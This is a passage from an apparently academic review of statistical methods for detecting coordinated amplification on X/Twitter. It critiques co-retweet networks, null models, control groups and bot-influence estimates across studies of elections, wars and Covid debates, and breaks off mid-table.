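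Piras, Rahmoun and Zheleva (2026), in *Political Narratives in the 2024 Moldovan Presidential Election*, show how much the length of the window affects the result. They studied 45,695 posts on X by 30,940 accounts from the months before the vote and the days after its first round. Like the ten-second study, they linked retweeters to authors, and they tried limits of 60 seconds, one hour and 24 hours:

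| Limit | Retweets included | Size of the network | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | a small fraction | much the smallest | highest |
| 1 hour | many more | much larger | lower |
| 24 hours | nearly all | largest | lowest |

Density is the share of possible links that are present. It falls as the limit gets looser, even though links are added, because each new retweeter typically adds only one or two links while the number of possible links grows with the square of the number of accounts. A network of 100 accounts with 100 links is ten times as dense as one of 1,000 accounts with 1,000 links.

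With a 24-hour limit, the "rapid" network is almost the whole retweet graph. Piras and colleagues accept that 60 seconds gives the best signal of coordination, but chose one hour because the stricter limit left so little to study. The main part of the one-hour network had 5,501 accounts. Its hubs included Moldovan president Maia Sandu, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, and several journalists and news outlets. One would expect people to retweet these accounts during an election about relations with Europe and Russia.

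The data collection may also partly explain why these hubs are so prominent, since some search queries specifically targeted replies to and retweets of leading political accounts. Piras and colleagues warn against reading the one-hour network as evidence of inauthentic coordination, because an hour is long enough to capture ordinary interest in a trending topic. The same warning applies to any study that uses a window this long.

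### Eleven groups in the Israel–Hamas war

Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Israel-Hamas War on X*, used no time limit but a much stricter similarity cut-off. They had 4.5 million tweets by 1.5 million accounts, nearly all from the first ten weeks of the war in 2023. They compared accounts by whom they retweeted and by the hashtags, web addresses, words and images in their posts. For each of these five behaviours, they calculated TF-IDF weights and cosine similarities and kept only the top 0.001 per cent of links. They then combined the remaining links and discarded groups with fewer than six members.

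This left 541 accounts in 11 groups. Shared retweets linked the accounts in eight groups, and copied text linked those in the other three. No links based on hashtags, web addresses or images remained after the cut, and no pair of accounts was linked by more than one behaviour.

Elmas and colleagues compared accounts by the authors they retweeted instead of the individual posts, so two accounts could be highly similar without ever having retweeted the same post. This helps find accounts hired to promote a client, because the client may post a hundred times a day and each hired account may share a different selection. But it also makes loyal readers of the same few sources look coordinated. One of the groups mainly retweeted the press office, the weekly paper and other accounts of the Ahmadiyya, a Muslim community. Nearly all of the group's other favourite accounts belonged to the same community,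 and Elmas and colleagues concluded that the group probably consisted largely of members sharing their own community's news.

The largest group mostly retweeted two accounts associated with Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Another, with eight members, retweeted an Indian fact-checking organisation almost exclusively and supplied 29 per cent of all retweets the organisation received in the data. Elmas and colleagues consider both groups more suggestive of inauthentic activity. They think four others, including the Ahmadiyya group and a Quaker campaign for a ceasefire, looked more like open advocacy. They judged this by reading the posts and looking up the promoted accounts, since the same rule had selected all 11 groups from the network. Even then, they say, a firm attribution would require more evidence about the individual accounts.

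They also checked the 191 posts that at least five members of a group had retweeted for misleading claims and found 12, all in three of the groups. A moderator who treated every coordinated group as a source of misinformation would therefore be wrong about most of them.

Elmas and colleagues chose strict cut-offs to avoid accusing people who merely had similar tastes, and acknowledge that they can't fully assess what the cut-offs removed. One filter dropped accounts that had retweeted fewer than five different authors, so it would have excluded even an obvious amplifier, such as a bot that retweeted a single client a thousand times, from the network.

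### A cluster of Covid contrarians

Efstratiou, Russo and Luceri (2026), in *Information Pathways in Online Science Communication*, divided 1.24 million tweets about Covid-19 research papers into 30-minute windows. Two accounts counted as similar if they retweeted the same posts in the same windows. The study again used TF-IDF and cosine similarity, but ranked accounts by eigenvector centrality instead of pruning the links, and classed the top 1 per cent, 306 accounts, as coordinated.

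Of these accounts, 96.4 per cent were "contrarians", who consistently opposed the scientific consensus on matters such as vaccines, compared with 29 per cent of the other accounts. Their bot scores were no higher than those of random samples of other accounts, which fits the British finding that coordination and automation are largely separate. They were not simply retweeting the most popular accounts either, since the account they retweeted most, a cardiologist opposed to Covid vaccines, ranked 385th in the network overall.

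Efstratiou and colleagues repeated the selection with other cut-offs:

| Share of accounts selected | Accounts | Contrarians | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 153 | 95.4% | 0.38 |
| 1% | 306 | 96.4% | 0.15 |
| 2% | 612 | 96.7% | 0.06 |

They conclude that the result is robust, and the make-up of the group does stay the same, but its size depends entirely on the percentage chosen. Doubling the percentage doubles the number of "coordinated" accounts, so we can't tell from the study how many there were. The falling density suggests a tightly linked centre with progressively looser surroundings and no natural boundary between them.

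The study's method also made near-total agreement within the group more likely. An algorithm inferred whether each account was "contrarian" or "conformist" partly from the retweet network, so accounts that retweet the same people are likely to get the same label. Eigenvector centrality also tends to give high scores to accounts in the most strongly linked region of a network, so a separate ring of 20 accounts promoting a vaccine manufacturer could have been perfectly synchronised and still scored close to zero. The study is better evidence that the most tightly linked accounts in this debate were contrarians than that only contrarians coordinated.

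### The same procedure with different settings

These two studies and the first White Helmets study all used TF-IDF and cosine similarity, but made different decisions at almost every other step:

| Decision | White Helmets | Israel–Hamas war | Covid science |
|---|---|---|---|
| What two accounts must share | Retweeted posts | Retweeted authors, or one of four other behaviours | Retweeted posts in the same half hour |
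| Minimum activity | 10 retweets | 5 different authors | 5 retweets |
| Minimum popularity | None stated | Authors with at least 5 retweeters | Posts with at least 10 retweets |
| What survives pruning | Top 0.5% of links | Top 0.001% of links | Top 1% of accounts |
| Groups | Components | Components of 6 or more accounts | One network with six clusters |

Requiring a minimum number of retweets works against TF-IDF, which gives the highest scores to accounts that share obscure posts. The Covid study removed every post with fewer than ten retweets before calculating any scores. This would have removed the post in the earlier example that had four retweeters and produced a similarity of 0.96. Such filters are useful in practice because they shrink the table and remove many accidental matches, but they also limit the search to campaigns above a certain size.

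All three teams chose strict settings to avoid false accusations, but none derived its cut-off from an estimate of how much similarity would arise without coordination. Two also checked how the results changed with other settings. Such checks can show that a finding is stable, but a pattern from shared interests can be just as stable as one from a campaign.

### Letting the data choose the time scale

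A fixed window also treats similar cases differently. With half-hour windows, retweets at 9:01 and 9:29 count as simultaneous, while retweets at 9:29 and 9:31 do not. Iannucci and colleagues replace the window with a gradual decline. The strength of the link between two accounts is

w = Σ e^(−βΔt) / (n − 1)

where the sum covers the posts that both retweeted, Δt is the time between their retweets, and n is the number of accounts that retweeted the post. A higher β makes the link weaken faster as the gap grows. If β is 0.1 per minute, two accounts that retweet an obscure post (n = 4) one minute apart get a link of 0.30. If they are half an hour apart, it is 0.017. For a viral post with 500 retweeters, even a gap of one minute gives only 0.0018.

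The researcher still has to choose β. Iannucci and colleagues try many values and keep the one that divides the network most clearly into communities, as measured by modularity. This method needs no labelled accounts, but a network can divide neatly without containing any coordination. A high β also leaves few strong links, and they acknowledge that modularity can produce spurious communities in sparse networks.

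The method builds a separate network in this way for retweets, hashtags, mentions and web addresses, each with its own β. Together these form a multiplex network, which has the same accounts in every layer but different links. An algorithm then looks for communities across all the layers at once. Keeping the layers separate makes it harder for an operator to hide coordinated hashtags among thousands of random retweets.

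Iannucci and colleagues tested 20 methods on 26 datasets in which the accounts belonging to an information operation were already known. They ranked the methods on each dataset and averaged the ranks, so that 1 would mean first place every time. These are the results for the full multiplex method and the methods based on retweets:

| Method | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Multiplex, four layers | 3.1 |
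| Retweet layer alone | 5.9 |
| Rapid retweets, 60 seconds | 11.1 |
| Rapid retweets, 30 seconds | 12.8 |
| Rapid retweets, 10 seconds | 13.7 |
| Number of shared retweets in a week | 15.4 |

The ten-second rule did worse than the looser versions, probably because many operations do not retweet that fast. The shared-retweet method came last of all 20, but it used neither TF-IDF nor cosine similarity, so a post with 500 retweeters counted as much as one with four. The retweet layer, which also links accounts by the posts they share but allows for popularity and time, came fifth. The test therefore supports using shared retweets if they are weighted carefully.

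The ranking depends on the measure as well. Iannucci and colleagues used a "weighted precision" of their own design:

weighted precision = Σ nₖpₖ² / Σ nₖpₖ

Here nₖ is the number of accounts in group k and pₖ is the share of them that belong to the operation. They set pₖ to 0 for any account left on its own, to penalise methods that split an operation into fragments. But this removes those accounts from both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so a method that found one correct pair and left every other account ungrouped would get a perfect score. When they averaged the ranks over six measures, the multiplex method came second, behind a simpler one that looks for accounts mentioning the same people at about the same time.

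An operation whose accounts write their own posts and seldom retweet will barely appear in a co-retweet network, however well its members coordinate, and changing the settings cannot fix this. In the test, the count of shared retweets failed to detect the Iranian campaigns, while the hashtag and mention layers did well on campaigns from Iran, Armenia and Russia that relied on text.

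## Telling coordination from popularity, activity and shared interest

Changing the settings also can't show how similar the accounts in the White Helmets, Israel–Hamas and Covid studies would have been without coordination. Two strangers can retweet the same posts because those posts were popular, because both retweeted hundreds of posts, or because they care about the same subject. Researchers can estimate this ordinary similarity by shuffling the real data to make a null model, or by comparing the suspects with control accounts, which took part in the same debate but have no known link to an operation. Shuffling adjusts fairly well for popularity and activity, but not for shared interests.

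### Shuffling who retweeted what

The usual null model for this purpose is the configuration model. A researcher lists every retweet on its own line, with the retweeter in one column and the post in the other, then shuffles the second column. Each account and each post keeps its original number of retweets, but accounts and posts are now paired at random. After thousands of shuffles, the researcher can estimate how many posts two accounts would both retweet by chance.

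Caldarelli, De Nicola and colleagues (2019), in *The role of bot squads in the political propaganda on Twitter*, use a formula that gives nearly the same answer without any shuffling. For shared retweets, the expected number of posts that accounts i and j have in common is about

kᵢ × kⱼ × Σ kₚ² / m²

where kᵢ and kⱼ are the numbers of retweets the two accounts made, kₚ is the number that post p received, and m is the total for the debate. Squaring kₚ gives popular posts most of the weight.

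Consider an invented debate with 100,000 retweets. Ten viral posts received 1,000 each, and 9,000 other posts received ten each. The viral posts produce more than nine-tenths of the overlap that chance predicts:

| Retweets made by each of the two accounts | Shared posts expected by chance | Probability of sharing three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 40 | 1.7 | 1 in 4 |

The p-values in the last column show why a count of shared posts means little by itself. Three posts in common would be surprising for the less active pair but ordinary for the more active one.

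Even 1 in 5,000 is weak evidence when there are many pairs to test. A debate with 10,000 accounts has almost 50 million pairs, so luck alone could give about 10,000 of them a p-value that low. Caldarelli and colleagues correct for this by controlling the false discovery rate. They sort all N p-values from smallest to largest, find the last one for which

pᵢ ≤ i × 0.01 / N

and accept that link and every link before it. On average, no more than about 1 per cent of the accepted links should then be flukes.

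The correction doesn't help with very active accounts, for which a tiny bias can be statistically significant. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) describes a search for accounts that amplified a coordinated Chinese-language group on Japanese-language X. Other accounts directed 1.83 per cent of their reposts at the group, which would be 183 reposts for an account with 10,000. If such an account directed 230 there, chance would be an unlikely explanation, but that would still be only 2.3 per cent of its reposts. The researchers therefore also required at least half of an account's reposts to go to the group.

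### Bots in the Italian migration debate

Caldarelli and colleagues collected 1.08 million tweets about migration from North Africa to Italy, posted by 127,275 accounts in January and February 2019. They kept a link between a retweeter and an author only if the retweeter had shared that author's posts more often than would be expected by chance. This left 14,883 accounts and 34,302 links.

Bots made up about 7 per cent of the accounts before filtering and about 2.5 per cent afterwards. Roughly 4 per cent of the bots survived the filter, compared with 12 per cent of the other accounts. Caldarelli and colleagues conclude that only a small minority of bots had a significant effect on the discussion. But the filter also removes accounts that retweet too little to stand out, such as a hired account that retweeted a minister only once.

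The bot labels came from a tool that uses only profile data, so they have the advantage of not depending on retweeting. However, its makers trained it on fake followers bought from online vendors. If it mislabelled even 5 per cent of the people in this debate as bots, about 6,000 of the 9,396 supposed bots would be people.

The filter also does less about popularity than it seems to. In the study's null model, the expected number of times that an account retweets an author is

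(posts the author wrote × retweets the account made) / all posts

This formula does not include the number of retweets the author's posts received. The model keeps each post's popularity but shuffles who wrote it, so it treats a famous minister's posts as no more attractive than anyone else's. If the minister wrote 100 of 200,000 posts and a supporter made 20 retweets, the expected number of retweets of the minister by chance is 0.01. Three such retweets would have a p-value of less than one in a million. The surviving links therefore show that accounts favoured certain authors, which ordinary supporters also do.

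Caldarelli and colleagues then looked at hubs, their term for the authors who reached the most important retweeters. The biggest was Matteo Salvini, then interior minister, with 3,473 retweeters in the filtered network. They report that the strongest hubs had more bots among their retweeters than average, but their figures show this for only two of the top 20, Salvini and Giorgia Meloni, who led another right-wing party. Salvini was barely above the average. Five of the 20 had no bots among their retweeters.

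The most striking finding was that some hubs shared bots. A group of 22 authors, nearly all from the governing parties and the right, shared 22 bots, each of which had significantly retweeted more than one of them. Nine of the authors were among the top ten hubs. One operator might have been running this "bot squad" for several politicians, or right-wing supporters might have been running automated accounts that retweeted the right's leading figures. There were about 150 bots in this part of the network, so most had significantly retweeted only one of the 22 authors. The paper doesn't give the proportion of human retweeters who had retweeted more than one, which would be the obvious comparison.

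### A p-value for every pair of accounts

Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, apply the configuration model to the similarity scores used in co-retweet networks. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose the indicators. They used retweeted posts, plus the hashtags and web links in original posts. For each indicator, they dropped accounts with fewer than ten relevant posts, then items that fewer than ten accounts had used, then accounts with fewer than ten different items left.
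2. Count how often each account used each item.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity of each pair of accounts, with TF-IDF weights.
4. Generate 100,000 random similarities for accounts with the same two levels of activity, by drawing items from the pooled list of all uses. Popular items come up more often because they occupy more of the list. Use these to turn the real similarity into a p-value.
5. Combine the pair's p-values for the three indicators, either by multiplying them or by taking the smallest.
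6. Combine the results for all of an account's partners into one score, and rank the accounts by it.

The p-value in the fourth step is

p = (1 + β) / (1 + B)

where B is the number of random similarities and β is the number of them that are at least as high as the real one. If 499 of the 100,000 are as high, p is 500 / 100,001, or 0.005. Adding 1 to each number keeps p above zero, since no finite number of random draws can show that a match is impossible.

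In data on a Cuban operation, the similarity expected under the null model rose with activity. The median was about 0.2 for two accounts that had each used hashtags ten times, and above 0.9 for two that had each used them 500 times. Very busy accounts look alike because they use the popular hashtags in roughly the same proportions as the whole debate. Silva and colleagues describe two real pairs that both had a similarity of about 0.74. The p-value was below 0.01 for the less active pair and above 0.9 for the more active one, but any fixed similarity threshold would have treated them the same way. These figures are for hashtags, which people can repeat as often as they like. Similarity based on retweets probably rises more slowly with activity, because people seldom retweet the same post twice.

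Silva and colleagues tested eight versions of the last two steps on nine operations that Twitter had identified. Multiplying the p-values at both steps worked best, with an average AUC of about 0.75, but the results varied enormously:

| Operation | AUC | Share of the operation's accounts that passed the filters |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuela 1 | 1.00 | 82% |
| Cuba | 0.97 | 85% |
| Ecuador | 0.93 | 29% |
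| UAE | 0.88 | 77% |
| Iran 3 | 0.76 | 82% |
| China 1 | 0.67 | 18% |
| Iran 4 | 0.63 | 9% |
| Iran 1 | 0.60 | 47% |
| Iran 6 | 0.34 | 71% |

The AUC of 0.34 for Iran 6 is worse than guessing, because the method tended to rank the control accounts as more suspicious than the operation's. Six of the eight versions scored below 0.5 on Iran 6. An investigator facing a new campaign would not know whether it resembled Venezuela 1 or Iran 6. The AUC also covers only accounts active enough to pass the filters, so the figure for Iran 4 excludes 91 per cent of that operation.

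Multiplying p-values across partners partly undoes the correction for activity. An account with 100 partners and an unremarkable p-value of 0.5 for each gets a score of 0.5¹⁰⁰, which is less than 10⁻³⁰. Two accounts that copied each other perfectly on one indicator and had no other partners would look far less suspicious, because their score could not fall below about 10⁻⁵. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the combined scores are not true p-values and use them only for ranking.

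### Why shared interests survive the shuffle

Silva and colleagues warn that some of the overlap they detect may come from shared interests, because their null model ignores topics and communities. For example, suppose a debate has 1,000 equally popular posts, 100 on each of ten topics. If two nurses care only about hospitals and each retweets 20 of the 100 hospital posts at random, they will have four posts in common on average. The configuration model lets them draw from all 1,000 posts, so it predicts an average overlap of 0.4 posts and gives an overlap of four a p-value of about 0.0008.

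People with different interests, by contrast, share less than the model predicts, because its shuffled accounts all draw on the whole debate while real accounts keep to parts of it. This may explain an odd result in the Cuban data. Fewer than 1 per cent of a sample of about 800,000 linked pairs had a p-value below 0.01, although chance alone would produce about 1 per cent and more than a fifth of the accounts belonged to the operation.

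To account for shared interest, a researcher could build the baseline by shuffling retweets only within each topic or community. A group with a common interest, such as nurses, would then look normal, but so might a campaign that had created its own community, because its coordinated retweets would be part of the baseline.

### Four definitions of chance

Null models for timing involve the same compromise. Silva and colleagues ignore when accounts act. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) takes the items that two accounts shared as given and tests whether the accounts shared them unusually close together in time. It uses data on 26 operations and seven kinds of behaviour, such as using the same hashtag or retweeting the same post.

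They measured the strength of the evidence as the average of −ln(p) − 1 over all pairs of an operation's accounts. This is 0 if the timing is what chance predicts, and higher if the accounts act closer together. They repeated the analysis with four null models, each of which preserves a different feature of the real timing. The second column gives the average signal for accounts that retweeted the same post. The third covers all seven behaviours and gives the share of cases in which a fast algorithm should be able to detect the operation:

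| What the null model preserves | Signal for shared retweets | Cases that should be easy to detect |
|---|---|---|
| The period covered by the data | 3.55 | 84% |
| The period in which each account was active | 3.43 | 81% |
| Each account's active days and usual hours | 1.61 | 54% |
| The times at which accounts shared each item | −0.15 | 36% |

The same retweets can therefore look like strong evidence of coordination or like none at all, depending on the model. None of the four models is simply the right one. Under the first two, all activity in the daytime or just after a post appears looks suspicious. The third accounts for people's daily routines but not for many people reacting to the same news.

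The fourth model allows for those reactions, but it did not suit the data, which include only a sample of the ordinary users in each debate. Many posts therefore have just two recorded retweeters, and for these posts the model always gives a p-value of 1, even if the retweets came a second apart.

Iannucci and colleagues also tested whether finding a dense group is evidence of an operation. They searched each network for an unusually dense set of accounts and compared its density with the density of sets found after shuffling the links' weights. With the model that preserves usual hours, they classed 51 cases as impossible to detect. The search still found a significantly dense group in 47 of them, but the median F1 score for recovering the operation was 0. Many real debates seem to contain tightly linked groups unrelated to the operation, so a significant cluster is only a reason to investigate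 further.

### Choosing control accounts

Control accounts should in principle account for everything a shuffle leaves out, because real people have interests, habits and favourite politicians, but they are hard to choose. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (2024) describes how its team built the control groups for the 26 operations that most recent studies use. For every hashtag that an operation's accounts had used, the team found other accounts that had used it on the same date, then collected up to 100 of each account's posts from the dates when the operation was active.

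They say what makes a good control group is debatable, and this one has two important weaknesses. One is that someone who used #election once may have little else in common with an operation that spent a year praising a particular president. If the operation's accounts look more alike than the controls do, shared politics could be the reason.

Second, the controls' histories are incomplete. Iannucci and colleagues found that the two crudest null models recovered the operations best. They suspect this is partly because the data collection produced short, sparse records for controls and long ones for the operations' accounts. Another possible reason is that Twitter missed accounts that imitated ordinary timing well, some of which may be among the controls.

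About half of the 9,822 operation accounts had enough activity to pass Silva and colleagues' filters, compared with fewer than 4 per cent of the 141,980 control accounts.

### Do states run operations together?

Comparison with control accounts changed the conclusion in a dispute over whether governments help one another with information operations. In *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) studied about 120 million tweets by 84,262 accounts that Twitter had linked to states. They looked for retweets, replies, mentions and quotes between accounts linked to different states, and concluded that thirteen states had engaged in "intentional, strategic interaction".

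Wang and colleagues found about 36,000 such interactions, or three for every 10,000 tweets. The low number does not refute the claim, since a secret arrangement might well be small, but it makes a baseline essential, and they did not have one. They explicitly assume that all interactions between accounts in state-backed operations are coordinated, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

Their two case studies differ in strength. In the first, 56 Cuban and 62 Venezuelan accounts promoted "teams" with names such as TeamGoal, and some owners described themselves in their profiles as team leaders. The profile text, rather than the number of edges, is decent evidence that the accounts were organised, but it does not show that the two governments organised them. Wang and colleagues also found users offering, through hashtags, to follow anyone who followed them, so some of the activity could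 have come from clubs for gaining followers.

In the second case, 329 Iranian accounts interacted with 54 Russian ones, and about 97 per cent of the activity was retweets of the Russian accounts. One of the most central Russian accounts claimed to be an unofficial account for Tennessee Republicans. Iranian operators who wanted material about American politics could have retweeted it because, like many Americans, they thought it was real.

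Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, repeated the search with control accounts. For direct interactions, they gave each account a suspiciousness score:

score = (S / Sᵢ) × (S / P)

S is the number of times the account retweeted accounts linked to the other state, Sᵢ is the total number of retweets it made, and P is the number of original posts by the other state's accounts. If 10 of an account's 50 retweets are of the other state's accounts, which wrote 200 posts, its score is (10/50) × (10/200), or 0.01. If 10 of its 5,000 retweets are of those accounts, and they wrote 20,000 posts, its score is only 0.000001.

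Pantè and colleagues then used Mann–Whitney tests to check whether the operations' accounts tended to score higher than the controls for the same two states. They tested both retweets and replies this way, and ran similar tests on five kinds of similarity, including shared retweets and copied text. None of the 197 tests was significant. Qatar's accounts and those of the joint operation by Egypt and the United Arab Emirates had seemed closely connected in the overall totals, but the p-value was 0.49 for retweets and 0.44 for replies. The lowest p-value they list is 0.39, for shared retweets between Armenian and Russian accounts.

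### What a null result leaves open

Pantè and colleagues' result removes much of the support for Wang and colleagues' conclusion, but it does not show that states never cooperate. A p-value of 0.49 means only that the test did not distinguish the operations' accounts from the controls, not that there is a 49 per cent chance that Qatar's operation was independent.

Such a test can easily miss a small group. Suppose that 20 of an operation's 4,000 accounts work with another state and outscore every control, while the other 3,980 behave like the 30,000 controls. The 20 accounts would raise the chance that a random operation account outscores a random control from 50 to 50.25 per cent. The standard error of that estimate is about half a percentage point, so the test would almost certainly miss them.

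Control data also existed for only seven of Wang and colleagues' thirteen states (both teams counted Egypt and the Emirates as one). There were none for Saudi Arabia, whose accounts had started the most interactions with other states' accounts. Two governments could also share targets, dates or software without their accounts ever retweeting one another.

Some groups may be impossible to find with any method. Iannucci and colleagues calculate the weakest signal that could reveal a small group of k accounts among n accounts. It is approximately

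√(2 ln(n/k) / (k − 1))

In a debate with 10,000 accounts, the threshold for signal strength is 0.81 for a group of 20 and 0.20 for a group of 200. If the signal is weaker than this, the false-alarm rate and the miss rate of any test must add up to at least 34 per cent. These thresholds are rough because the formula assumes that all pairs are independent and that every member coordinates equally. Even so, a failed search is much weaker evidence against a small campaign than against a large one.

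### Campaigns that the detector has not seen

Another approach is to train a detector on examples of both operations and legitimate groups. This works only if new operations resemble old ones and differ from ordinary communities. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (Vargas, Emami and Traynor, 2020) tested this with ten operations and four comparison groups: members of the US Congress, British members of parliament, security researchers, and accounts chosen roughly at random. Politicians are a difficult test case because they openly work together to promote messages.

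For each group and day, the team built six networks, including one of direct retweets and one linking accounts that had retweeted the same account within a minute. They described each network by seven numbers, such as the number of accounts and the average degree, and trained a standard classifier on the resulting 42 numbers. The researchers had already sorted the accounts into groups, so the classifier did not have to find them.

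When the classifier was trained on earlier activity by the same operations and communities, its F1 score was 0.98. On operations and communities absent from its training data, its best score was 0.71. It detected 88 per cent of the operations' activity, but only 60 per cent of the activity it flagged came from an operation. The operations differed so much that training on some of them did not help much in detecting the others.

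Operations made up a quarter of the groups in that test. When they made up a tenth, only 28 per cent of the groups the classifier flagged were operations. The published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about a fifth of legitimate activity. If one group in 100 were an operation, only about one flagged group in 23 would be an operation.

Vargas and colleagues examined the ten days with the most frequent false alarms. On three of them, a community was reacting to an event. Members of Congress were responding to the State of the Union address and to the president's declaration of a national emergency, both in February 2019, and British MPs were marking Remembrance Sunday. The researchers found no such explanation for the other seven days, which had little activity. They conclude that coordination is a matter of degree, and that forcing a yes-or-no decision could lead a platform to suspend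 legitimate users.

### Campaigns organised on WhatsApp

Real people who join a campaign are especially hard to tell from control accounts. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) compares how accounts' behaviour changed over time and reports that operation and control accounts differed less in a Venezuelan and a Ugandan campaign than in others. It notes that some campaigns employ real people.

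Before India's 2019 general election, Jakesch, Garimella and colleagues (2021, *Trend Alert*) watched people organise in 664 public WhatsApp groups that supported the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP). They found messages for 75 campaigns, each asking members to post a particular hashtag on Twitter at a set time. The messages linked to Google documents with about 60 ready-made tweets on average, and some asked people to alter the wording slightly before posting.

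One message scheduled a campaign for 9 a.m. on 19 March with the hashtag #ModiMeinHaiDum, which praised Prime Minister Narendra Modi as strong. By 9:05, 68 accounts had posted almost 500 of the prepared tweets. By the end of the day, 416 accounts had posted them, and the hashtag had appeared in 46,000 tweets.

The WhatsApp messages and the documents prove there was an arrangement. The party's official Narendra Modi app offered the same prepared tweets for 42 of the 75 campaigns, which shows who was involved. Of the 50 accounts that joined more than ten campaigns, 16 had profiles describing their owners as members of the BJP's social media wing, and six belonged to prominent BJP politicians. Jakesch and colleagues say they could not have established the coordination from Twitter data alone.

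A co-retweet network would have missed most of these volunteers, who pasted the prepared text into new posts and usually joined only one or two campaigns.

Comparing the text of posts works much better. Under all 75 hashtags, more than 20 per cent of the original posts repeated another post's text. Hashtags named after Indian cities hardly ever had that much repetition. Jakesch and colleagues used this pattern to identify 1,131 hashtags that supporters had probably pushed in the same way. Repetition shows that people copied from a common source, but not who wrote that source or whether anyone was paid.

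The researchers found no sign of payment, and they consider the occasional participants genuine supporters, so although the campaigns were coordinated, it's debatable whether they were inauthentic. *Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion* (2023), which uses the same data, describes the hashtags as not necessarily different from natural political trends.

By August 2020, Jakesch and colleagues had seen no significant action by Twitter against the participants. Accounts like these would be missing from a platform's list of information operations. A researcher who chose control accounts by hashtag could even count them as people acting independently.

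## Whether amplifying accounts spread messages further

Even messages that prove an arrangement, like those in the Indian WhatsApp groups, do not show that the arrangement worked. In the five-account graph, Ana received 11 retweets, and Dan made six of them. If somebody hired him, the buyer paid for those six but presumably also wanted other people to retweet Ana. The graph doesn't show how many of the other five retweets Dan prompted, if any.

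Coordinated accounts' share of retweets is easy to confuse with the share of users they reach. Dey, Luceri and Ferrara (2024), in *Coordinated Activity Modulates the Behavior and Emotions of Organic Users*, studied about 3.5 million tweets about Gaza from September and October 2023 and classed 1,034 accounts as coordinated. Only 1,766 of the 1.33 million other users, about one in 750, ever retweeted or replied to a coordinated account. Yet the paper reports that 10.5 per cent of other users' retweets were of these accounts, and concludes that coordinated messages spread through at least a tenth of the network. Either those 1,766 users retweeted coordinated accounts more than a hundred times each on average, or the percentage leaves out everybody who never interacted with them.

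Dey and colleagues also found more sadness, fear and pessimism in people's posts after contact with coordinated accounts. They did not compare these people with others who had no such contact, and a war had just begun, which could also explain the change.

### Bots in the first 2016 presidential debate

Rizoiu, Graham and colleagues (2018), in *#DEBATENIGHT*, estimated that bots were 2.5 times as influential as people. Their data were 6.5 million tweets by 1.45 million users from the two hours around the first debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. They defined a tweet's influence as the number of later retweets expected to descend from it. Because Twitter's records do not show the path of a retweet, they averaged over all possible paths, giving each earlier sharer a probability of being the source proportional to

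followers × e^(−rΔt)

where Δt is the time since that account shared the post and r is 0.00068. If time is in seconds, an account's pull halves every 17 minutes.

In the earlier example, Ana (9,000 followers) posted at 9:00, Dan (1,000 followers) retweeted her at 9:50 and Eve retweeted the post at 10:00. The formula gives Dan a 46 per cent chance of being Eve's source. The published calculation squares each probability, which gives Dan an influence of 0.21 retweets and Ana 1.50. Without squaring, Dan's influence would be 0.46 and Ana's would be 2, since both retweets descend from her post. Squaring exaggerates the advantage of the most likely source. An account with a 90 per cent chance gets 81 times as much credit as one with a 10 per cent chance, instead of nine times as much.

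A user's influence is the average for all their tweets and retweets, so posting more does not raise it by itself. An appendix instead describes a sum, which would tend to increase as a user posts more. In a test on simulated cascades with known paths, the estimates ranked users much as the true values did, with a correlation of 0.88. The test doesn't show whether people in the debate chose their sources as the formula assumes.

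The bots also varied widely, which the averages don't show. The average bot had ten times as many followers as the average person, but the median bot had 190 and the median person 253. Follower numbers are an input to the influence formula, so a few bots with huge audiences could account for much of the 2.5 figure. Some of these may have been news organisations, because BotOrNot gave organisations high scores and Rizoiu and colleagues knowingly counted highly automated ones as bots.

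### Bots compared with verified accounts

*Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events* (González-Bailón and De Domenico, 2021) seems to contradict this result. The study covered tweets by about 880,000 users during the French yellow-vest protests of 2018 and about 630,000 users around the 2017 Catalan referendum. The researchers put Twitter-verified accounts that behaved like bots into a separate "media" group, which included news organisations, journalists and public figures. This group made up less than 1 per cent of users, but its members received by far the most retweets per account, even after controlling for their numbers of followers, accounts followed and retweets made.

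Bots were still slightly more central than people, so the two studies agree on which of those groups came out ahead. Most of the apparent conflict comes from their definitions:

| | 2016 debate | Yellow vests and Catalonia |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of influence | Estimated later retweets per tweet | Retweets received |
| Credit for passing on others' posts | Yes, along guessed paths | None |
| Automated news accounts | Counted as bots | Mostly in the "media" group |
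| Bots compared with people | 2.5 times as influential | Slightly more central |

Moving well-known automated accounts out of the bot group would lower that group's average in the debate study too. The second study classed about four in ten users as unverified bots. If many of them were people, the two groups would look alike, so labelling errors probably also narrowed the gap in that study.

Neither result settles whether amplifying accounts spread messages further. The number of retweets bots receive measures how often their own posts are shared, not how much their retweets help spread other accounts' posts. The debate study's method can credit an account for retweeting, but the amount of credit depends on assumptions about which users saw which posts.

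González-Bailón and De Domenico also tested whether bots had distorted the prominence of news outlets. Outlets that ranked higher on Twitter than on the web had more bots among their retweeters, but they also had more humans, and the share of bots was no higher. This is decent evidence that bots were not the main cause of the difference in rank, but it does not cover every way of using bots. In Annenberg School for Communication's *Twitter Bots May Not Be as Influential as You Think*, González-Bailón says that hijacking hashtags and gaming the ranking of posts would need separate studies.

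### Links between coordinated and other accounts

Cinelli and colleagues studied 49,331 tweets from the 2019 British election debate that coordinated accounts had retweeted but not written. They classed 1,192 of the 205,277 retweeters as coordinated because their retweets were similar. They then rebuilt each cascade by assuming that people retweet a post from the account they follow that shared it most recently.

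| Average | Coordinated accounts | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Steps from the author | 1.26 | 1.56 |
| Minutes before retweeting | 259 | 354 |
| Accounts that retweeted directly from them | 0.61 | 0.53 |

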